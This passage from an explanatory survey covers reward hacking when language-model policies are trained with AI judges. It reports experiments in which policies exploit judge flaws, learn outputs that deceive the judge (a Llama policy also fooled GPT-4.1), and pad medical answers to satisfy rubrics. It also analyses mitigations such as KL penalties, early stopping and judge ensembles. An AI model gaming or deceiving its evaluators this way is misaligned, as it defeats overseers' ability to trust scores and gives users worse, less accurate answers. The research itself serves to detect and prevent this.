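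With 14 kinds to choose from, 12 correct predictions out of 12 can hardly be luck, although the 12 runs come from only three starting policies. Exposure's lead over the false-positive rate is smaller when predicting which kinds the policy exploits at all. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited kind at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone does so 93.7% of the time. Testing only the judge therefore gives a useful list of kinds the policy might exploit, but it is less reliable for deciding which of them comes first.

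Lyu and colleagues ran a more demanding test in six further runs. They planted only two kinds in each run, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs in which the kind with the higher exposure ranked lower on one of exposure's two components. In four runs, that kind had the lower false-positive rate, but the policy produced it about four to six times as often as the other. In the remaining two, the policy produced it somewhat less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often. In all six runs, the policy exploited the higher-exposure kind first.

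Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would start. The starting step was close to inversely proportional to exposure, so the predicted start is around step 138 at an exposure of 2 and around step 67 at an exposure of 4. The 90% prediction window runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. In the six runs with two kinds, exploitation started at 62–73% of the predicted step, which is inside the window but consistently early.

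### What happens after the first flaw

In four repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of worthless answer, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure predicted which of the remaining kinds would spread first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone did not predict it in any. Two of the rules blocked the kind that had originally spread first, but another kind replaced it with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. So patching the most obvious flaw may achieve very little if another flaw has nearly the same exposure.

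Exposure at the start doesn't predict what spreads later. In three of the six runs with two planted kinds, one kind spread first, but the other had replaced it by step 300. This happens because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average. Suppose the judge accepts the first kind 61% of the time. Once that kind fills most groups, the average reward is about 0.61. A second kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time now beats that average, so the policy produces more of it.

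This takeover can happen only if the policy keeps producing the second kind in the meantime. With the same two false-positive rates, it happened in one run but not in another, where the second kind had already disappeared from the policy's output and the first remained. Chance therefore has considerable influence on where a run ends up, even when the first step is predictable.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

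Lyu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited a flaw in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. Some kinds of flaw had exposures of up to 9.4 on the easy problems, but exploitation of them still didn't spread.

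The reason lies in how GRPO weights a reward. In a group of eight answers where the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. (The earlier figure of 2.65 for a single approval used a standard deviation computed by dividing by eight, while this formula divides by seven.) On a hard problem, honest attempts usually fail, so a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to get a reward. On an easy problem, several correct answers are rewarded too, so the worthless answer gets a smaller advantage. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems, which gives a typical advantage of 1.7–2.0, and 61–67% of answers to easy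 ones, which gives 0.7–0.8.

The worthless answers that the judge rejects matter too, because the update makes them less likely. Averaged over accepted and rejected cases, the push toward a kind of answer is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A worthless answer becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. For example, if the judge accepts a worthless answer half the time and accepts 20% of all answers, the worthless answer's average normalized advantage is +0.75, and the policy learns to produce it more often. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers, the advantage is −0.29, and the policy learns to produce it less often.

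The same formula probably explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocking rule. The kind of wrong answer with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, close to the judge's 26% acceptance rate for all answers, so the policy could gain almost nothing from it. When weighted by how often the policy produces each kind, the formula separated exploited from unexploited kinds slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%).

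Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since the two sets also differed in their mix of sources. The effect would be weaker without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though an accepted answer to a hard problem would still get about twice the advantage.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main caveat is that these policies had been taught to give worthless answers. Lyu and colleagues ran three controls without planted answers, using the most vulnerable judge and the hard problems, and saw no exploitation in 300 steps, whereas all three matching runs with planted answers led to exploitation. In another run without planted answers, the policy produced five worthless answers out of 76,800. The experiments therefore show which flaw spreads first once a policy already triggers several, but provide little evidence about how a policy comes to trigger a flaw.

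The policy was also small, and the detectors looked only for known kinds of worthless answer, so a larger policy might find others. Newer judges vary in how well they reject the known kinds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on about 85% of the problems, though it rejected nearly all other worthless answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of the problems. The team didn't train a policy against it because its highest possible exposure was so low.

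A policy can learn to exploit a judge's flaw without planted answers if the judge wrongly rewards something the policy already does. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small policies with judges that saw no reference answer. Within tens of training steps, the judges were accepting many more fluent but wrong solutions. A weak policy often writes wrong solutions, so it presumably encounters this flaw often from the first step.

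Predictions of timing may also fail to carry over to other training setups. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 runs in which models wrote code for tests with known loopholes and no language model judged the answers. A policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach cheating in half its answers. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem, the learning rate and chance all affected how long this took. For example, ordering the problems from easy to hard made it happen sooner.

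This is consistent with the result on which flaw comes first, because all the flaws in one run share the same problems and settings. But the formula for the starting step may not hold with a different learning rate or problem order.

### Creature metaphors at OpenAI

Natural cases are rarely documented in this detail, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one from the company's own products. It reports that OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, and that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

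ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers from its training runs that contained creature words with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

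OpenAI doesn't say how it computed this reward or mention a language model judge, so the case is evidence about flawed rewards in general. But it resembles CHERRL's word bias. The company wanted playfulness, some playful answers happened to mention goblins, and training reinforced the mentions along with the playfulness.

Training used the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them as with them. OpenAI thinks the models' own outputs made this worse, because some of them became examples for later fine-tuning. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

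OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although the Nerdy personality was never an option in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of them.

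## Judge accuracy and the alignment of the trained policy

When policies exploit a judge's mistakes, using a more accurate judge often helps. But labeling accuracy is a poor guide to how well the trained policy will serve the user, and two results from the GPT-3 experiments help explain why.

In the matrix games, only 61% of GPT-3's labels were correct, but the agents chose a correct outcome 88% of the time, because an agent has to find only one of the correct outcomes.

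For the "versatile" negotiator, by contrast, GPT-3 and the small network labeled about equally well, but Kwon and colleagues found a much larger gap between the agents trained on those labels. The gap arose because the network answered "no" 96% of the time.

### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose an untrained Alice plays 100 negotiations. The new hire would call 30 of them versatile. In another 20, Alice gives everything away at once, and in the other 50 she keeps repeating one proposal. Each of these judges labels 70 of the 100 correctly:

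| Judge | Approves, of 30 versatile | Approves, of 20 giveaways | Approves, of 50 repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confuses giving in with versatility | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The earlier formula for GRPO's average push compares the judge's approval rate for a style with its overall approval rate. With a perfect judge, the push would be +1.53 for versatile bargaining and −0.65 for every other style. With the judge that makes random errors, the pushes are +0.57 and −0.24, so Alice learns in the same direction but a little over a third as strongly. With the judge that always answers no, the push is zero for every style, so Alice learns nothing.

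With the judge that confuses giving in with versatility, the push is +0.54 for versatile bargaining, +1.22 for giveaways and −0.82 for repetition. At first Alice does become more versatile, about as quickly as with the random errors, but the giveaways spread faster. If repetition has died out and the two remaining styles are equally common, the judge approves 83% of all negotiations but still only 67% of the versatile ones. The push for versatile bargaining is then −0.45, and further training removes the behavior the new hire wanted.

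### Random errors mostly cost time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a noisy reward still teaches the right thing. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers that a policy gives to some prompt. Let $J$ be the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Under a simplified model of GRPO,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

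where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive while the policy gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over.

The judge with random errors has a $J$ of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the one that always answers no has a $J$ of 0. If half of the small network's rare approvals of "versatile" were right, its $J$ would be about 0.04, even with an accuracy of 70%.

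In this model, any judge with a positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, though this may take a long time. Ten times as much training late in the run cuts the share of wrong answers a hundredfold if the judge never rejects a correct answer, but only tenfold if it sometimes does. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative, as the theory predicts.

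Moderate noise in the rewards does little damage to training. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO while randomly flipping some of the rewards. With clean rewards, the model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks. Wrong approvals lowered the average more than wrong rejections did: it fell to 47.8 when 10% of correct answers were marked incorrect, and to 46.8 when 10% of incorrect answers were marked correct.

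Developers can also correct for a judge's errors if they know its error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests this with a judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. One of its corrections subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, which changes the reward for an approval from 1 to 1.29 and for a rejection from 0 to −0.14. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 on average, and a correct one earns 1, as with a perfect judge. Policies trained with the corrected rewards performed nearly as well as those trained on error-free rewards.

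### Errors that depend on the answer

All of these results assume that the judge has one error rate for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers. The judge that confuses giving in with versatility breaks this assumption. Its $J$ is 0.67 − 0.29 = 0.38, almost the same as for the judge with random errors, but Alice ends up giving everything away.

*The Illusion of Diversity* notes that its analysis of noise doesn't apply to errors that depend on the answer. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small calibration set and leaves rates that vary with the question to future work. A language model's mistakes depend heavily on its input, so these experiments are closer to a best case than to a prediction of how well training with a real judge would work.

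A systematic error can also have little effect on a judge's accuracy score. If a certain kind of bad answer makes up 0.5% of the untrained policy's output, always accepting it lowers the judge's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The policy may still learn to give that kind of answer all the time. Wang, Hao and colleagues reproduced reward hacking by adding a known bias to a judge. Adding random noise to the same judge would probably have caused much less reward hacking.

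### Rewards that hardly vary

A judge can also rank every answer correctly and still train the policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks in the right order, and *reward variance* as how much the reward varies over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt. Unlike variance, accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

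Suppose a policy gives good and bad answers equally often. One judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variance is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A variance 1,600 times smaller therefore makes this minimum about 12 times larger. The minimum applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, because the policy barely changes.

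Stretching the scores would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Stretching doesn't help if a judge's scores vary widely across text in general but little across the policy's own outputs. A judge that mainly separates gibberish from fluent text can greatly improve a very weak policy but hardly improve a fluent one. The best judge therefore depends on the policy, and a ranking of judges on a fixed benchmark can't account for this. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses, but when the real differences are tiny, this also magnifies the judge's random errors.

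With yes/no rewards, a judge that approves 4% of negotiations, as the small network did for "versatile", will approve none in 72% of groups of eight, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. For a perfect judge that approves 30%, this happens in 6% of groups. Kwon and colleagues used REINFORCE rather than GRPO, but it has the same difficulty when an agent is almost never rewarded.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a policy can learn faster from a very inaccurate reward than from a perfectly accurate one. For example, suppose a reward scores the best of ten possible answers far above the rest but ranks the other nine in reverse order. It ranks only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 20%, but a policy trained on it will still move toward the best answer, as in the matrix games.

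That proof covers a simplified policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable weight, and it assumes exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. These results don't justify choosing inaccurate judges, because the theorems are about the speed of improvement, and Razin and colleagues expect less accurate rewards to be more prone to reward hacking.

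### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) directly tested whether a judge's agreement with a gold-standard judge predicts what a policy trained with it learns. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores.

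Some of the judges output a score immediately, while the *reasoning judges* write out their thinking first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The reinforcement learning mostly reduced badly formatted output, from 5–10% of cases to less than 1%.

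Liu, Yu and colleagues used these judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies were based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

Krippendorff's alpha, here multiplied by 100, measures each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b. For numerical scores, it is 100 if the two judges always agree and about 0 if their scores match no better than chance. A value of 87.8 means that the squared differences between the scores are about 12% as large as they would be by chance, not that 87.8% of the scores are right.

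| Training judge | Agreement | Policies according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Very high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
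| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Worse reward hacking than medium effort |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b explains very little of this. The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did. But most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge kept improving on gpt-oss-120b's scores.

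Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. This matches what Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models. A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either, at any of four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1.

The 14B judge used a separate rubric for each instruction, written by gpt-oss-120b, both when learning to score and when training the policy. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement to 89.72, the highest in the table, but the policies still ended up reward hacking.

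Distillation seems to have mattered most. Without it, the 4B reasoning judge's agreement fell by less than one point, but the policies trained with it looked like those trained with non-reasoning judges. More reasoning helped too. The low-effort judge wrote about 43 tokens before scoring, the medium one about 200 and the high one about 980. Agreement also rose with effort, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the reasoning itself.

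### What the high scores were made of

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to deceive the judge, so these numbers alone don't show that reasoning judges succeeded. The policy wrote outputs that a language model would take for excellent answers but that didn't do what the user had asked. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of these outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

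The scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably when the policies learned strategies like this. A shorter experiment might have shown a modest improvement and led to a recommendation to use reasoning judges.

The prompt for the judge, gpt-oss-120b, already contained a rule against answers crafted to get a high score. The team added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

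The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In this study, GPT-4.1 judged the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The format and instructions also differed from those in training. The Llama policy still scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the part with hard technical questions.

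Liu, Yu and colleagues later trained an 8B reasoning judge to compare two answers instead of scoring one, and used it to train Llama again. The resulting policy, which also deceived its judge, scored even higher than the earlier one, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions. A non-reasoning judge trained for the same comparisons picked the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the reasoning judge. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to ordinary reward hacking.

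The most likely explanation is that distillation copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so a policy that learned to get undeserved high scores from the copy could also get them from the original. A judge that had learned only to match the scores would have more weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so gpt-oss-120b could detect when a policy exploited them. If this is right, both kinds of policy served users badly, and the main difference was whether the gold-standard scores showed it. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the explanation doesn't account for GPT-4.1, which must have had a similar weakness for some other reason.

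It is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere. Only the Llama policies reached such scores on the benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the Qwen-based policies' lower scores to differences between the starting models. The judges, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

A study from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, provides better evidence for stronger judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions that came with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers met each criterion in one pair of runs, and gpt-oss-120b did so in the other. Everything else was the same.

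The reference was the majority vote of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On answers from the untrained policy, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the reference on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were marking unmet criteria as met.

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria that the training judge had started accepting since the last check, 25 steps earlier. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly accepts ten equally important criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

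| Run | Exploitation rate, start of training | Exploitation rate, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the apparent progress at each check appeared only in that judge's scores. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise, so a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

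Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

The judges' errors were systematic. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong approvals. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A stronger judge of this type seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

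### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A perfectly accurate judge would still reward only what the rubric contains. To test the effect of this limit, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model to the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

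The panel's separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The policy learned to write answers that were about 2.8 times as long and made more claims, including more false ones.

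The 78.4% figure partly reflects the wording of the prompt. In the comparison without rubrics, the researchers told the panel to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That's a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it is also another written objective, and no doctors or patients compared the answers. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

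A better judge reduced this problem. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Even in science, though, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

### A judge's strength depends on how it is used

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges, using the same medical rubrics. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst policies was therefore about half the best policy's improvement over the untrained model.

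On a subset of 1,000 conversations with a tighter length limit, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 0.296 and 0.317. The gpt-oss-120b policy probably scored low mainly because it had learned to write very long answers, which the test cut off at about 4,000 characters. It reached that limit in 97% of its answers, compared with 4% for the untrained model.

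The judge that was stronger in one study trained the lowest-scoring of these four policies in the other. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had it check each criterion, while Liu, Harrington and colleagues had it read the whole rubric and give a single rating, with little or no reasoning. The test also favors the runs with shorter answers, and it was graded by GPT-4o-mini, one of the five training judges. Still, the result makes it hard to call a judge strong without specifying the prompt, the rubric and the policy it trains.

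### When the measure of truth is another model

Nearly all of these studies measure success by a stronger model's scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, states that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". Mahmoud and colleagues say the same about their panel. The deceptive Llama policy shows how much this limitation can matter.

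A gold-standard judge is more useful for finding reward hacking than for ruling it out. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, at least one judge must be wrong about the change, and it is more likely to be the training judge, because the policy was trained to raise that judge's scores. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both judges share. The declines in gold-standard scores that Gao and colleagues measured are therefore fairly convincing, but the earlier rises are less so, because the gold-standard model had also labeled the proxies' training data.

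Choosing a gold-standard judge from a different company than the training judge probably makes shared weaknesses less likely. The experiment with the deceptive policy doesn't test this, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, but they don't rule out that the panel shares some weaknesses with the training judges. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem, but they measure only part of what users want from an open-ended answer.

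Checking the gold standard against people is the natural next step, and Mahmoud and colleagues did this with medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct approvals and correct rejections:

| Model | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
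| gpt-oss-120b (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The experts' labels support the ranking of the two training judges, although the gap between them is only four to six points. But gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so there is no strong reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a criterion that gpt-oss-120b accepted. Some of the 15–28% exploitation in the runs with the stronger judge may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The rise from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge is harder to explain that way, though each setting had only one training run.

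The experts also labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that no one had trained against these judges. Those labels show how well the panel evaluates ordinary answers. The experts would also have to label answers from a policy after hundreds of steps of optimization to find out whether the panel can evaluate those. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a small sample would have been enough, because every output they read was deceptive. If only 5% of outputs were deceptive, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 60.

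## Ways to keep the proxy tied to the objective

Developers can try to limit drift by restricting how far the policy moves, improving the reward, searching for flaws in the judge, or asking people for more labels. Most of these methods have reduced drift in at least one test, but each works against only some of a judge's errors.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty assumes that the judge is fairly reliable on answers like those the policy gave before training. If training could maximize the penalized reward perfectly, the final policy would be

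$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer that was rare at the start therefore needs a higher score to become common. Suppose the judge gives ordinary answers 0.5 and good answers 0.8, but gives 1.0 to an exploit, a worthless answer that fools it:

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Exploit |
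|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 31.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 16.2% | 80.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.1% | 57.2% | 42.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

A penalty of 0.1 works well here. A penalty of 0.5 keeps the exploit rare but also prevents most of the learning, and a penalty of 0.02 has almost no effect. To choose the right value in advance, the developer would have to know how common the exploit is and how much the judge overrates it.

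The KL penalties that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried with non-reasoning judges didn't prevent reward hacking. The penalties may have been too weak to counter the judges' errors, but the numbers in the table don't apply directly because GRPO rescales rewards. A much stronger penalty would probably have stopped the hacking, but also prevented most of the improvement.

Training fewer weights also limits how much the model changes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LoRA cut the share of answers that reached the 4,000-character limit from 42.9% to 1.4%, and the HealthBench score hardly changed (0.296 to 0.295). With a pair of judges, however, LoRA lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.295.

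Early stopping requires a more trustworthy measure than the training judge, such as human labels or a test with an answer key. The developer saves the policy at intervals and keeps the version that scores best on this measure. The best time to stop depends on the flaw in the proxy, as Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. When the reward model favored long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, the proxy score and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. In coding tasks, true performance collapsed abruptly once the policy learned to pass visible tests without solving the problem.

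A stopping point from one run is therefore a poor guide to when to stop the next. Early stopping also fails if the better measure has the same weakness as the judge. The gold-standard scores of the deceptive Llama policy kept rising, so a developer who relied on them would have kept training.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a different penalty from their definition of a correlated proxy. It compares how often the trained policy and the base policy take each action in each situation. If these frequencies are $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi_0}$, the difference between them is

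$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{\mu_\pi^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}} - 1,$$

and training maximizes the average proxy reward minus $\tilde{\sigma}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The penalty is small if the proxy's correlation $r$ with the true reward is close to 1.

This penalty is especially large when rare behavior becomes common. Suppose human drivers stand still on a highway ramp in one of every 10,000 recorded moments, and the trained cars do so in one of every five. Then $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 20. If a behavior goes from 20% to 40%, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.5, so the penalty for blocking the ramp is 40 times as large. The KL divergences for the same two changes are 1.34 and 0.10, a ratio of about 13.

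The worst-case training of Liu, Sun and Zheng leads to a similar penalty. Let $P$ be how far the policy's average proxy reward is above the base policy's, in standard deviations. The policy's gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

$$r P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

A policy that gains $P$ on the proxy must have a $\chi^2$ of at least $P^2$, so the penalty applies only to the amount above that minimum. For example, with a correlation of 0.4, a proxy gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 4.5, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.15. If $\chi^2$ is 5 instead, the bound is −0.12, so the policy could be worse than the one it started from.

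The guarantee holds only if the trained policy does nothing that the base policy never did. It also requires a value for the correlation, which nobody knows exactly. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. A user could estimate the correlation by labeling a sample of the base policy's behavior, though the estimate would be rough with few labels.

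They tested the method in the five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. It achieved a higher worst-case reward than the older penalty and a comparable true reward. The higher worst-case reward is expected, since the method maximizes it. The older method did worse partly because it estimates $\chi^2$ with a second network, which the original implementation had trained too little. Training that network longer made the older method more robust.

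In another version, the designer lists the features the true reward could depend on, such as commute time and acceleration, and only their weights are uncertain. The worst-case weights show which features the policy is neglecting, which helps the designer repair the proxy. But this version lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. Writing that list would be most of the difficulty for an objective like "versatile".

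### Several judges

Combining judges that make different mistakes should reduce the reward an agent can get by exploiting any one mistake. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that a plain average isn't enough. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 led to a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores from using each judge separately (0.296 and 0.338).

They then used the judges' confidence. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and a program reads the probability it assigns to every rating. Suppose judge A puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5, while judge B puts half on a 1 and half on a 5. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3. Each judge's weight is

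$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance of its rating}},$$

which is 0.92 for A and 0.20 for B. The combined rating is therefore 3.9, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

A separate rule applies when the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30%. The program then replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this rule affected about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly below DeepSeek by itself, but both techniques together gave 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

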